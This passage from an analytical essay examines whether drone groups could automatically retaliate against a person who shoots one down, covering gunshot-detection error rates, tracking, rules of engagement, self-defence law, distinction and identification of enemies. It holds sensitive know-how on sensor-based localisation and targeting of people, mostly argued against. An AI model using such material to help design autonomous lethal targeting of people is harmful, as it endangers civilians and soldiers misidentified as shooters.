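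Wang and colleagues put a set of six microphones at each of the four corners of a field and played recorded gunshots through a loudspeaker. The average location error was below about 6.5 metres over areas of up to 25,000 square metres, roughly a square 160 metres on each side, and under 15 metres over an area almost twice as large. They achieved this partly by using a sound from a known place to correct for tilt and compass error, which cut direction errors from 3–9° to less than 2.5°. They could make this correction once, at installation, because the microphones then stayed still, whereas a drone turns and tilts throughout its flight.

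In a separate recognition test with no rotors overhead, their software correctly identified 113 of 138 gunshots (82%) and mistook 17 of 140 other sounds for gunshots (12%).

Companies claim much longer ranges. The German firm Quantum Systems has fitted a 150-gram sound sensor to its Vector drone, and iHLS's *Ukraine Tests Airborne Acoustic Sensor on New Recon Drone* gives the sensor's range as 2.5 kilometres for small arms and 15 kilometres for artillery. A range without an error rate is of limited use for finding one person. Sound takes about seven seconds to travel 2.5 kilometres, in which time a running man can cover 30 metres, and a 3° error in the bearing at that distance shifts the estimated position by 130 metres.

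### How often a report of gunfire would be right

Even a good detector's reports of gunfire can often be wrong if gunfire is a rare cause of loss. Suppose that gunfire causes 15% of losses, and that the detector catches 90% of those but also reports gunfire in 5% of losses with other causes. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any test. Out of 1,000 lost drones, gunfire brings down 150, and the detector catches 135 of them. It also wrongly reports gunfire for about 43 of the other 850. Its reports of gunfire are therefore right in 135 of 178 cases, or about 76%.

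In general, the share of reports that are right is

(p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of losses that gunfire causes, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of other losses that it wrongly blames on gunfire.

Now suppose that the drones are near a firefight in which nobody is shooting at them. Some of the shots will coincide with a dead battery or a jammed radio. If the software wrongly reports gunfire for 20% of the other losses, it makes 170 false reports alongside the same 135 correct ones. A report of gunfire is then right only about 44% of the time, so the software would be right more often if it attributed these losses to something else.

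Soldiers in a firefight may well shoot at drones, so gunfire should cause a larger share of drone losses there. If that share is 40%, a report is right 75% of the time, even with the higher rate of false reports. But the software can't tell from the noise alone whether soldiers are shooting at drones or only at each other, and the figures from Ukraine are far too rough to establish the share.

The detector in this example is also better than the one Wang and colleagues tested, which detected 82% of gunshots and had a false alarm rate of 12%. About 87% of that system's gunshot reports were right, but roughly half of the sounds in the test were gunshots. With the same rates, and gunfire causing 15% of drone losses, a report would be right only about 54% of the time. This comparison is loose because the test measured how often the system mistook other sounds for gunshots, not how often it wrongly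 blamed gunfire for a lost drone.

Even if the group knows that gunfire brought down the drone, it still has to find the shooter. Suppose it picks out the right person 80% of the time when there really was gunfire. Then the 76% falls to about 61% (0.76 × 0.8), and almost four reports in ten lead to a person who did not shoot the drone down. Near the firefight, the 44% falls to about 35%. Identifying the shooter also does not establish that the person is an enemy.

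### Losing the shooter

Microphones pick up a gunshot for only an instant, so a camera then has to take over. The camera turns to the estimated position, and the software finds the people there and starts tracking one of them. If the position could be off by 20 metres in any direction, the search area is about 1,250 square metres and may contain several people, such as fruit pickers.

Recording in all directions at once makes this easier. In an early test at a Dutch airbase, the sensor maker Microflown AVISA and Delft University of Technology put a sound sensor and a fish-eye camera on a small aeroplane. They used the direction of each blast to find the matching piece of video, according to UAS Vision's *Microflown Avisa Mounts Acoustic Vector Sensors On Board Unmanned Aircraft*. A drone group could use the same method to see who was standing where at the moment of the shot, rather than several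 seconds later, unless a tree blocked the view.

The drones can still lose track of the man when he moves. If he goes into a house and they lose sight of him for 30 seconds, he could walk 45 metres in any direction, so the drones would have to search more than 6,000 square metres. The group's confidence in its original identification should fall with every second he is out of sight. When someone comes out, the software must decide from position, movement and appearance whether it is the same man, who may have left his rifle and jacket inside. A group has an advantage over a single drone because it can watch the back door as well as the front, but that doesn't help much if three men of similar build come out together.

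Crowds cause the same confusion, even without walls. When two people pass close to each other, the software can swap their tracks and may then follow the wrong person with no sign that anything has changed. None of the gunshot tests above involved following anyone after the shot. A system can be good at detecting things and still lose track of them. *Review and Simulation of Counter-UAS Sensors for Unmanned Traffic Management* describes a ground system that listens for drones. It detected them 99.5% of the time with 3% false alarms, but it often missed a drone's path when other drones were flying too. Tracking people in a street is a different problem, so the parallel is rough.

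### How much more drones and sensors help

Using several drones and several kinds of sensor makes reports of gunfire much more reliable if their errors are independent. A report from the single detector described earlier had a 76% chance of being right. If two drones with that detector must agree before the group reports gunfire, the chance rises to about 98%. Each drone raises a false alarm in 5% of losses with other causes, so both do so in only 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). However, the group misses 19% of real cases, up from 10%, because both drones must detect the shot.

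Mixing sensors also helps, because rotor noise affects microphones but not cameras, and darkness makes it easier for an infrared camera to find a flash. With a third or fourth bearing, the software can also discard one that differs greatly from the others, such as an echo that only one drone picked up.

But the 98% figure assumes that the two drones make mistakes independently. If both run the same software and one mistakes a nail gun for a rifle, the other probably will too. If the second drone makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, its agreement adds nothing and the figure stays at 76%. Drones near a firefight may all detect the same shot that wasn't aimed at any of them, and someone could deceive every drone within range by playing gunshots through a loudspeaker.

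Errors in position can also be shared across the group. Adding bearings reduces random error, with four times as many roughly halving the typical error, but it does not reduce a compass error common to all the drones. Such an error could arise if identical drones carry equipment that disturbs their compasses in the same way, as something apparently did on the Brazilian range. If two drones are each 100 metres from the gun, their correct bearings cross at a right angle. If both compasses are off by 9° in the same direction, the lines still cross at a right angle, with no sign of the error, but they do so about 22 metres from the gun.

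A third drone might reveal the error, because the three lines would usually fail to meet at one point. But they would rarely meet at one point even with ordinary errors of 8° in each bearing, so the software could easily miss the problem. Checking the compasses against landmarks before the flight would help more than adding another drone with the same fault.

Some mistakes remain even when every sensor works properly. If the farmer fires at crows just as drone 3's motor fails, all five microphones can correctly detect a gunshot, the bearings can cross at his position, and a camera can show him holding the gun. The group would still be wrong to attribute the drone's fall to his shot. Video of drone 3 at that moment might reveal the mistake, but only if another drone's camera was pointing at it.

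## When may someone who shoots at a drone be attacked and pursued?

The man in the orchard may be a lawful target because of who he is or what he is doing. If he belongs to an enemy force in an armed conflict, the side operating the drones may generally attack him whether or not he fired. If nobody knows who he is, only his conduct can justify an attack, and that justification weakens as soon as he stops shooting. Outside armed conflict, killing him just for destroying a drone would almost certainly be unlawful.

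Cole and colleagues explain that rules of engagement may be stricter than the law, so a lawful attack can still be against orders. The rules must never permit an attack that the law forbids.

### Who he is and what he did

The US military's general orders on the use of force are its 2005 Standing Rules of Engagement (Department of Defense, 2023, partly redacted), which the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* still cited. Under these rules, a senior authority can declare an army, militia, terrorist group or other force hostile. US troops may then attack its members without waiting for a hostile act or hostile intent. Without such a declaration, they normally need to see one or the other.

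Firing at a drone is weak evidence of which force a man belongs to. An enemy infantryman eating breakfast is as much a target as one who has just fired, and a policeman from the drones' own side doesn't become an enemy by mistakenly firing at one of them. To attack someone for his status, the group must identify him as a member of the hostile force. Cole and colleagues let the people who draft orders either require visual identification or accept a combination of other means, such as thermal imaging, sound analysis and the way a tracked object moves. If an order requires visual identification, the drones can't attack someone they have only heard.

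Whether an army justifies its drones' reply by the shooter's status or by self-defence also affects the villagers. A commander may set a stricter rule than the law does and forbid any attack that would foreseeably harm civilians. Cole and colleagues say that such restrictions generally apply to attacks that carry out a mission, not to self-defence. If the army labels the reply "self-defence", the villagers on the road could therefore lose this protection, though the legal limits on civilian harm would still apply.

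### What unit self-defence requires

If nobody has declared the man's side hostile, or nobody knows which side he is on, the commander has to rely on unit self-defence, which is the authority to defend the unit against a hostile act or hostile intent. Under the US rules, this is an obligation as well as a right, while some countries treat it only as a right. Deliberately shooting down drone 3 would probably count as a hostile act.

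Force in self-defence must be necessary, and under the US rules it is necessary only while the other side continues its hostile acts or shows hostile intent. When there is time, troops should also warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. Cole and colleagues allow force only if peaceful alternatives have failed, are unavailable or would not be enough. Soldiers under fire may be unable to leave, but the remaining five drones can usually climb or fly away. If nobody depends on the drones to watch the road, it is hard to see why they would need to kill the man.

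Force must also be proportionate. The US rules allow a response stronger than the attack, so answering a rifle shot with a small bomb isn't automatically excessive. But the nature, duration and scope of the response should not exceed what the defence requires. If the shooting would end once the drones moved 500 metres away, the defence may not require a bomb.

The law of armed conflict uses "proportionality" for a different test, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose a bomb would stop the rifleman but would probably also kill two fruit pickers. Stopping one man who threatens only drones is a small advantage, so the attack would probably fail this test even if the drones had no other way to stop him.

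Soldiers can often increase force gradually. Cole and colleagues list the steps as being present, giving warnings, pushing or restraining someone, using weapons such as batons, and finally using firearms. A small armed drone can hover, flash a light and perhaps play a recorded warning, but after that the only force it can use may be its bomb.

Cole and colleagues identify hostile intent by looking for both capability and intention. They list aiming a weapon and ignoring a warning as possible signs, but say that no checklist is conclusive. Under the US rules for naval and air operations, commanders should also consider intelligence and political and military factors. A rifle pointed at drone 4 may mean something different during a tense week at the border than during the crow-shooting season.

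The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* says that rules of engagement are particularly useful when a commander cannot reach higher authority. The US rules leave the decision to someone at the scene who can weigh the circumstances. A supporter of automatic retaliation could argue that a reply rule serves the same purpose for drones with a jammed radio link, but an officer who switches on the rule at dawn cannot weigh the circumstances of a later attack.

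Countries also differ on how far self-defence extends. Some let a commander restrict it, and some apply the terms "hostile act" and "hostile intent" to force used to carry out a mission, not to force used in self-defence. Guides such as the handbook by Cole and colleagues and the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* help allies draft their orders, but they don't remove these differences. If three of the five drones belonged to one country and two to its ally, the same shot might justify a response by only one country's drones.

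The two approaches also differ on what commanders may do when their orders don't mention an action. US commanders may generally use any lawful weapon or tactic for a mission unless a superior has restricted it or reserved the decision. Under the approach of Cole and colleagues, commanders must assume that, apart from self-defence, they may do only what their orders authorise. They would therefore need express permission for automatic retaliation unless it counted as self-defence, which gives armies a reason to call it that.

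### A shooter who has stopped and fled

The US rules allow troops to pursue and engage forces that have committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent, but only "if those forces continue to commit hostile acts or demonstrate hostile intent." The shot that brought down drone 3 shows that the man committed a hostile act, but not that he is continuing. A reply rule that let drones pursue and kill a shooter because of a single past shot would omit the requirement that the hostility continue.

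Suppose drone 5 is 300 metres from the orchard and flies there at 15 metres a second, arriving after 20 seconds. The clause covers an attack on the man if he is then aiming at drone 4, but not if he has put down the rifle and is standing with his hands up. It is harder to decide whether the clause covers an attack on him if he is running towards the houses with the rifle still in his hand.

The shooter may be running to a better firing position, as soldiers often move after firing. Under the US rules, an "imminent" use of force need not be immediate. If he has already destroyed one drone and still has his rifle, a commander could reasonably fear that he will shoot again. Once in cover, he might destroy another drone or, if a patrol is coming down the road, kill a soldier.

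But he may also be leaving, and under the same rules, troops should give an attacker the chance to withdraw. If software treated withdrawal as hostile intent, he would be killed for obeying the warning. His rifle makes him capable of another attack, but his intent has to be inferred from what he does now. Unless he aims again, takes up a firing position or does something similar, the pursuit clause probably doesn't allow the drones to attack him, though they could still follow him with a camera.

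But if being followed frightened him into shooting again, the software would record a new hostile act, and the clause would seem to allow an attack even though the pursuit had provoked the shot. The rules don't address this, probably because their drafters expected a person to notice it.

Other rules on pursuit are no more permissive. Cole and colleagues permit pursuit of forces that continue to show hostile intent, but add that orders may restrict it for military or political reasons. When US forces evacuate civilians from a foreign country, they may pursue an attacker only if he remains a threat to US persons or property. A threat to the mission alone isn't enough. Within the United States, a commander may sometimes order troops to chase stolen weapons or vital equipment if the chase is immediate and uninterrupted and no police are available. That rule wouldn't justify pursuing the shooter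 here, because its purpose is to recover equipment and drone 3 is already lying in the orchard.

None of this protects a fleeing member of a declared hostile force in an armed conflict. Retreating soldiers can return to fight, and the law generally allows their enemy to attack them as they flee. If two men flee with identical rifles and only one belongs to such a force, the drones' side could lawfully attack him but not the other.

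### The dispute over unit self-defence

Lawyers disagree about whether unit self-defence is a separate legal right. Henderson and Cavanagh, Australian air force officers writing in a personal capacity, argue in *Unit Self-Defence* that it is only a concept from rules of engagement. They divide it into a limited power to exercise the state's right of national self-defence, a reminder that criminal law lets people defend themselves and others, and an order to use force when certain triggers are present.

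None of these does much to justify an attack by the drones. National self-defence requires an attack on the state, and shooting at one cheap drone may not be serious enough to count. Self-defence under criminal law protects people, and the man in the orchard poses no danger to the operator at her post. A reply rule fits the description of an order with triggers almost perfectly, but ordering an unlawful killing doesn't make it lawful.

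Many military lawyers instead regard unit self-defence as an inherent right that needs no special mandate. A commander under fire can therefore respond at once, without asking whether the shot amounted to an attack on the whole country. But the right exists to defend a unit, and its supporters developed it mainly for troops and for crewed ships and aircraft. In an online discussion of their post, Henderson asked a reader who had written on self-defence whether his article considered using force to defend the drone itself, and it did not.

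Other critics think that the US rules have stretched self-defence too far. Corn, who was a US Army colonel, argues in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* that they apply a framework meant for national self-defence to units and individuals, which blurs the difference between self-defence and attack. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) argues that because the rules use a single standard for attacking people on the basis of their conduct, many soldiers have wrongly come to see self-defence as their legal ground for using force in war.

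The confusion may have led to civilian deaths. An investigator told Gaston (2017) that the way US troops used self-defence and hostile intent was "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. This is one person's judgement, though Gaston says that military studies reached similar conclusions. But a very narrow view of self-defence, common in Europe, can stop troops from protecting civilians, and a British soldier told Gaston that it made his comrades more likely to be killed. Waiting does much less harm, however, when the only thing under fire is a drone.

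### Killing a person over a machine

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A frightened soldier may fire at an unclear figure because waiting could get him killed, but a commander can have a robot hold its fire and move closer for a better look, accepting that it may be destroyed. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), calls Arkin the primary advocate of the view that programmers may eventually make autonomous weapons follow every applicable law. Even so, Arkin's argument counts against automatic retaliation, because he treats the ability to absorb a shot as one of the main benefits of using a machine.

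A drone may be protecting people. If a patrol is walking towards an ambush and the drones are its only warning, someone who shoots them down is helping to kill the soldiers. The US definition of a hostile act covers this case because it includes force that impedes a mission. But the danger to the soldiers is what justifies retaliation here, so the software would have to establish that they are in danger at that moment. If the patrol has already returned to base, shooting at the drones threatens only equipment.

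Cole and colleagues treat property in a similar way. They offer wording that permits deadly force to defend property when its loss would create an imminent threat to life. They also offer separate rules for property whose loss endangers nobody, ranging from a ban on any force to permission to kill. Some countries restrict deadly force in defence of property, so national law may prevent an army from choosing the most permissive rule.

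The US rules for guarding bases and for operations inside the United States allow deadly force to protect a few kinds of property, including property, such as explosives, that would create an imminent threat of death or serious injury if an unauthorized person had it. This rule might allow deadly force against a man who picked up the bomb from drone 3, but not against one who shot the drone and ran away, because the rule exists to prevent theft or sabotage and he has already done the damage.

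The closest US guidance on defending a machine with no crew may be the rules for satellites. A commander may protect a satellite by moving it or switching it off. Before using force, commanders must carefully consider how well they can determine their satellites' condition. If they respond, they should prefer local, temporary and reversible effects and avoid action that could escalate hostilities. These rules show that a commander can defend an uncrewed machine without destroying whoever threatened it, although they were not written for drones and debris in orbit raises its own problems.

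Deterrence doesn't solve the legal problem either. Self-defence is meant to stop an attack that is happening or about to happen, while force used to punish a finished attack is a reprisal. The UN General Assembly declared in 1970 that states have a duty to refrain from armed reprisals. During an armed conflict, the law also forbids reprisals against civilians. A government would therefore have trouble defending "automatic retaliation" as self-defence.

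### A soldier, a villager and a farmer

In an armed conflict, the principle of distinction requires the parties to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Guidance that the International Committee of the Red Cross issued in 2009 sets three tests for direct participation:

- Harm: the act must be likely to hurt a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
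- Direct causation: the harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
- Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act must be to support one party to the conflict at the expense of another.

The guidance isn't binding and some military lawyers dispute parts of it, but its tests are a common starting point.

These tests don't apply to an enemy soldier, because his membership of the armed forces already makes him a target. The drones' side may attack him before he fires, while he fires and as he runs away, unless he is surrendering or out of action. It hardly matters whether he meant to hit drone 3. Membership alone doesn't make a soldier a target if his state isn't a party to the conflict.

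If a villager shot down the drone to help the enemy, he loses his protection from attack while he takes part. Destroying a military drone probably meets the test of harm, his bullet caused the loss directly, and he acted in support of one side. Under the 2009 guidance, taking part can include his withdrawal from the orchard, so he may remain a target for a short time after the last shot. He regains his protection once he has clearly left the operation, for instance by hiding his rifle and going back to work. If the drones find him mending a fence an hour later, they may not attack him, though the authorities may arrest and prosecute him.

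If the villager regularly fought for an organised armed group, however, the guidance would treat him as a fighter until he left the group, even while he was mending the fence. The drones would need more evidence of that role than one shot.

The farmer thinks that drone 3 belongs to a burglar looking for an empty house. His shot causes just as much military harm, and just as directly. But he isn't trying to help either side, so the belligerent nexus is missing and he remains a civilian. Under the guidance, an act's purpose depends mainly on its outward circumstances, not on private motives. That leaves some room for argument, but a man defending his home against a supposed thief isn't fighting in a war. If he then aimed at soldiers, they could defend themselves, but only against that threat.

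All three men may look the same from the air, because each has a rifle, fires once and runs for the houses. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the attacker to treat that person as one. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but many other countries are. Whether software could find the facts that distinguish the three men is a technical question, but the law does not permit an attack based on the software's guess.

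The duty to take precautions makes it harder to justify attacking on a guess. An attacker must do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful, and must take constant care to spare civilians. What is feasible depends on the situation. A soldier under fire may have two seconds to decide, while a drone group can often wait, circle and contact its operator, at the risk of losing another machine. Arkin's point therefore matters legally, because an army that can wait has a weaker excuse for not checking.

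Cole and colleagues give a checklist of questions for planned attacks: whether orders permit the attack, whether the target contributes to the enemy's military action, and whether another target would offer the same advantage with less danger to civilians. Even if every answer favours the attack, those responsible must keep watching and reconsider if the situation changes. A drone group that checks the man only once, at the moment of the shot, would not meet this standard.

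### The wounded and those who surrender

A fighter can become legally protected from attack during a pursuit. The law forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This includes people who clearly show that they want to surrender and people too badly wounded or ill to defend themselves. The protection lasts as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape.

Running away isn't surrender, so the drones may still attack an enemy soldier who flees. If he stops, drops his rifle and raises his hands, they may not attack him, even though they can't handcuff him or take him to a camp. In Ukraine, soldiers have surrendered to drones and followed them to the other side's lines. A commander who sends drones after people should therefore expect some of those people to surrender.

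Wounded attackers are harder to judge. A man shot in the leg remains a target if he is still firing, but nobody may attack him if he is unconscious. If he is crawling, the case is less clear, because he may be trying to reach his rifle or to get help. Someone has to look again after each strike to decide whether he may still be attacked, and the answer may change within seconds.

Attacking until the target is destroyed, as Swarmer's bombers do, may therefore be sensible against a tank but not against a person. The law requires an attack on a person to stop once he can no longer fight or has surrendered. A reply rule that kept drones attacking until the shooter was dead would break the law whenever he was first wounded too badly to fight.

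### When there is no armed conflict

If the two states at the border are at peace, soldiers can't be attacked just for belonging to the other army. US forces must then follow the principles and spirit of the law of armed conflict. Human rights law also applies to policing and similar operations, and it generally allows the authorities to kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Shooting a man for destroying a drone that protected nobody would fail that test.

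A state could instead claim national self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves that right if an "armed attack" occurs. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks and that a mere frontier incident is not. In Iran v. United States (2003), it did not rule out that mining a single warship might be enough. The United States takes the broader view that any unlawful use of force may trigger the right.

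Bringing down one small drone with a single rifle bullet, with nobody hurt, almost certainly falls below the court's threshold. If another state's missiles destroyed several large drones, the case for meeting the threshold would be stronger. The absence of a crew probably matters too. Under the US rules for air operations, commanders are to consider whether an object in the air is uncrewed before using force against it, but the published text includes no explanation of how this should affect the decision. Governments faced such questions in 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone.

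The state must also know who attacked it. If the farmer fired, he wasn't acting for any government. If a border policeman from the other state fired, his government may say that drone 3 had entered its airspace and that he was entitled to stop it. At a disputed border, both governments could sincerely claim the orchard. Even if the software correctly detects a deliberate shot at the drone, it might treat a policeman's lawful act as an attack.

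An automatic reply to hostile intent would be even harder to justify. Leys examines force used in anticipation of an attack, which some lawyers think the Charter rules out. He applies a standard from a 19th-century dispute over the steamboat *Caroline*, under which the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." If the man raises his rifle towards drone 4, the need may be instant. But a drone that can fly away has a choice of means, and the risk of losing a cheap machine hardly makes the need overwhelming.

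Leys found only two earlier papers that seriously considered how autonomous weapons would fit the law on starting a war, while lawyers had written far more about whether such weapons could obey the law during one. Some of the uncertainty about the orchard may therefore come from a lack of attention rather than from disagreement.

Pursuit across a border creates a separate problem, because armed aircraft that enter another state without its consent usually violate its sovereignty, even if they are following the right man. Governments sometimes claim a right to pursue armed groups into a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them. Many other states reject this claim, and it would be hard to apply to a single farmer. "Hot pursuit" doesn't justify the crossing either, because, as Cole and colleagues point out, the term belongs to law enforcement at sea.

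The US rules restrict border crossings even for chasing pirates or rescuing people. If pirates flee into another country's waters or airspace, US commanders should make every effort to get that country's consent before they continue the chase. Ships may enter foreign waters without permission to rescue people in danger, but only if the crew knows reasonably well where those people are. They may not enter to search. It would be odd to let drones cross a border to search for a gunman when a ship may not cross one to search for survivors.

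Cole and colleagues give drafters several ways to deal with this in advance. An order can ban entry to an area, set a minimum distance from it, or allow entry only for listed reasons, which may include self-defence. The self-defence exception needs care because, if the software counts the whole pursuit as self-defence, the exception lets the drones cross the border whenever the man does.

### Is the existing law enough?

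The ICRC thinks existing law already limits such weapons severely, but that states need a new treaty. It argues that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and can't hand this judgement to a machine. Armies now use autonomous weapons mostly against things such as missiles, radars and warships, which are military by nature. A person's protection, by contrast, can change quickly before a strike, as it does when the man drops his rifle. The ICRC therefore wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. This ban would cover the reply rule even on a battlefield with no civilians.

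Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics*, rejects a general ban on autonomous weapons. Schmitt, then a professor at the US Naval War College, was answering a Human Rights Watch report that called for one. He separates weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully, such as a rifle used to shoot a civilian. He thinks lawyers should judge autonomous weapons the same way, case by case, and that an early ban could prevent the development of weapons that would harm fewer civilians than existing ones.

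His argument is strongest where the surroundings are simple. Existing law might allow an automatic attack if the drones are over an empty stretch of front line, everyone below belongs to a declared hostile force, and the software can recognise surrender and serious wounds. The ICRC's objection would then rest more on its view that a human must make the judgement, and better sensors wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

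Schmitt also relied on assumptions that fit the orchard case badly. He wrote that no country was considering weapons that would hunt people without limits on area or type of target, and that future systems would attack only targets that met criteria set in advance. The reply rule could be limited to an area, but "whoever shot at us" is a weak criterion because it includes the farmer. In 2013 he also wrote that no fully autonomous weapon had moved beyond the design stage. Since then, a Swedish drone has chosen and struck its own target in a test, though that target was a vehicle.

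Leys is more hopeful about self-defence. He argues that, with the right rules, autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law on starting wars, partly because a state can tolerate a first strike against a machine. Under this approach, the drones over the orchard would move out of range and report the shot to their operator rather than retaliate for the loss of drone 3.

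## Can software tell whether the shooter is an enemy?

Software cannot reliably tell whether the shooter is an enemy, and the shot itself is weak evidence. Soldiers often fire at drones from their own side, and so do police, peacekeepers and frightened civilians. Software can look for other evidence, such as a uniform or a coded radio reply, but each kind is missing or misleading in common situations. Trained crews with far better equipment than a small drone carries have still shot down friendly jets and an airliner.

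Suppose from here on that the shot over the orchard was real and that the drones have found the man who fired it.

### Who shoots at drones

The radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov says in 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs* that Ukrainian interceptor crews sometimes destroy their own side's drones because they have so little time to identify them. Other crews hesitate to attack an unfamiliar aircraft that may be a Russian drone on its way home, because they fear it is an expensive one belonging to Ukrainian intelligence. A Ukrainian drone operator quoted in Sandboxx's *Ukraine's electronic warfare fight against Russian drones is so chaotic* said that confused infantry soldiers sometimes try to shoot down every drone they see.

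Russian troops also have trouble identifying their own drones. Their mobile fire groups often don't know the flight paths of friendly drones, according to *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies*, the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media's summary of a Moscow Times report from April 2026. Some soldiers who shoot down a friendly drone present the wreckage as Ukrainian to collect a reward.

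On 25 February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone belonging to Customs and Border Protection, the federal border agency, near Fort Hancock, Texas (Reuters, 2026). The agencies involved called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it had been flying in military airspace, in a joint statement quoted in *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026). Earlier that month, border agency staff had fired a laser at what they took for a Mexican cartel's drone. Several news outlets reported that it was a party balloon, according to *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026). If the border agency's drone had belonged to a group with a reply rule, the group would have correctly identified the attack as deliberate and gone after American soldiers.

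A case from Lebanon looks more like the orchard. On 26 October 2025, UN peacekeepers near the border town of Kfar Kila shot down an Israeli drone that they said had flown aggressively over their patrol. The peacekeeping force, UNIFIL (2025), says another Israeli drone later came close to a patrol and dropped a grenade, and a tank then fired towards the peacekeepers. Nobody was hurt. In the BBC's *UN peacekeeping force in Lebanon shoots down Israeli drone* (2025), an Israeli spokesman says the first drone was on a routine intelligence flight and posed no threat, and that Israeli forces dropped the grenade towards where the drone fell and did not fire at the peacekeepers. Neither account suggests that software chose the response. But the shooters were neutral, they fired deliberately, and the two sides still disagree about whether they had a reason to.

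Civilians shoot at drones too. In June 2024, a 72-year-old man in Florida fired a pistol at a Walmart delivery drone because he believed drones were spying on him.

### What the drones could check

Military aircraft and ships carry equipment called identification friend or foe (IFF). One set transmits a coded question, and a friendly set with the right code answers it. A correct answer is strong evidence that the other party is a friend, but a friendly set may fail to answer because it is broken, switched off or loaded with an old code. The people in the orchard may have no set at all. Farmers and village policemen don't carry one, and few infantrymen do, partly because a transmitter can help the enemy find them. If nearly everyone on the ground is silent, software can infer almost nothing from a man's silence about which side he is on.

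A map of friendly positions would help the software recognise soldiers and police from the drones' own side, as long as it is complete and current. A patrol that last reported five minutes ago could have walked 450 metres, far enough to be in the orchard while the map still shows it on the road. Allies may use a different map, and jamming can stop the updates. The map also doesn't help with civilians, because nobody records their positions. If the software treats everyone who isn't on the map as a possible enemy, it puts the farmer in the same category as an enemy rifleman.

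The drones could also look at the shooter's clothes and weapon. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that when two uniformed armies fight, a weapon needs to match clothing to an enemy uniform only about as well as a human soldier could in a similar situation, and that machines can already do this. It also argues that machines can reliably recognise standard signs of surrender, such as laying down arms and raising hands. But it separately considers conflicts in which fighters dress like civilians, and a disputed border with farmers, police and perhaps irregular fighters is closer to those.

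Recognition gets harder with distance because each pixel covers more of the scene. Suppose a drone's camera has a 60° field of view and produces an image 1,920 pixels wide. At 100 metres, the image covers a strip about 115 metres wide, so each pixel covers 6 centimetres. A 90-centimetre rifle is then about 15 pixels long, and its barrel is thinner than one pixel. A flag on a sleeve may fill a single pixel. At 300 metres, the whole rifle is 5 pixels long and could be mistaken for a rake.

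If the camera zooms in to a 10° field of view, each pixel covers less than a centimetre at 100 metres and the rifle is easy to see. But the image is then only about 17 metres wide at that distance. If the estimate of where the shot came from could be off by 20 metres in any direction, the shooter may not be in the picture. Smoke, leaves and darkness also make him harder to see. An infrared camera can find a person at night, but it records heat rather than colour, so flags and camouflage patterns largely disappear.

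Software can also fail when a scene differs from those in its training data, as probably happened when drones in the Swarm Forge trial proposed attacking civilian pickups. Disguise can defeat recognition too. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre describes a test by the research agency DARPA in which engineers spent days training a detector on Marines walking around. Eight Marines then tried to approach it unnoticed, and all eight succeeded, two of them by hiding under a cardboard box. Newer software would probably detect people under a box, but people who want to avoid recognition will keep trying methods that aren't in the training data.

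Neither trial measured how often software mistakes one armed man for another. A useful test would have to include armed men from several sides and civilians who carry guns, because a detector that finds every rifle can still fail to identify which side the rifleman is on.

The man's behaviour over time is probably the best evidence in the orchard. A farmer may go back to shooting at crows, while a soldier may join other armed men or move to a new firing position. Ten minutes of observation by drone 5 from high up may reveal more than any single picture. But the man could shoot again during that time, and if the drones frighten him, he may run or raise his gun whichever side he is on.

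Several weak signs can together be strong evidence. A man in enemy uniform who walks back to a known enemy position is very likely an enemy. But signs can also share a cause. If a jammed link stops both coded replies and map updates, a policeman will fail to reply and be missing from the map for the same reason. Software that treats these as two independent signs of hostility will overestimate the chance that he is an enemy.

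### From 61% to 52%

In the earlier example, about 61% of gunfire reports led to the person who had shot down the drone. If 85% of those shooters are enemies, the person the group designates is both the shooter and an enemy in about 52% of cases (0.61 × 0.85).

The 85% is an assumption and could easily be too high. Vladyslav Voloshyn, a spokesman for Ukraine's forces in the south, says that Russian troops shoot down one in six of their own drones, according to *Fiber-optic cable breaks, manufacturing defects, and "friendly fire"* from the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET. He attributes nearly one loss in four to technical faults and manufacturing defects, and one in five to broken fibre-optic cables or dead batteries. Even if Ukrainian action caused all the remaining losses, about 38% of the total, Russian troops would account for about 30% of the drones lost to either side's action (17 out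 of 55), and enemies for only 70%. Replacing 85% with 70% lowers the 52% to about 43%.

Voloshyn, a Ukrainian spokesman, was citing intercepted Russian messages and has reason to make Russian troops look incompetent. Jamming may have caused some of the other losses, which would make the Russian share of shooters even higher. The share of enemies could be even lower on a quiet border, where most people with guns may be farmers and police.

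In the 52% figure, picking out anyone who didn't shoot the drone also counts as a mistake. At a front line, some of the people wrongly picked out would be enemy soldiers, and so lawful targets, but near a village most would not be.

A better sensor or a stricter rule could raise the figure, but by very different amounts:

| Change | Designations that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Every shooter in the area is an enemy | 61% |
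| The group always picks out the right person after a real shot | 64% |
| Two detectors with independent errors must agree | 67% |
| The group never mistakes another cause for gunfire | 68% |
| A separate check on identity passes 90% of enemies and 20% of other people | 83% |
| The same check, but it passes half of other people | 66% |

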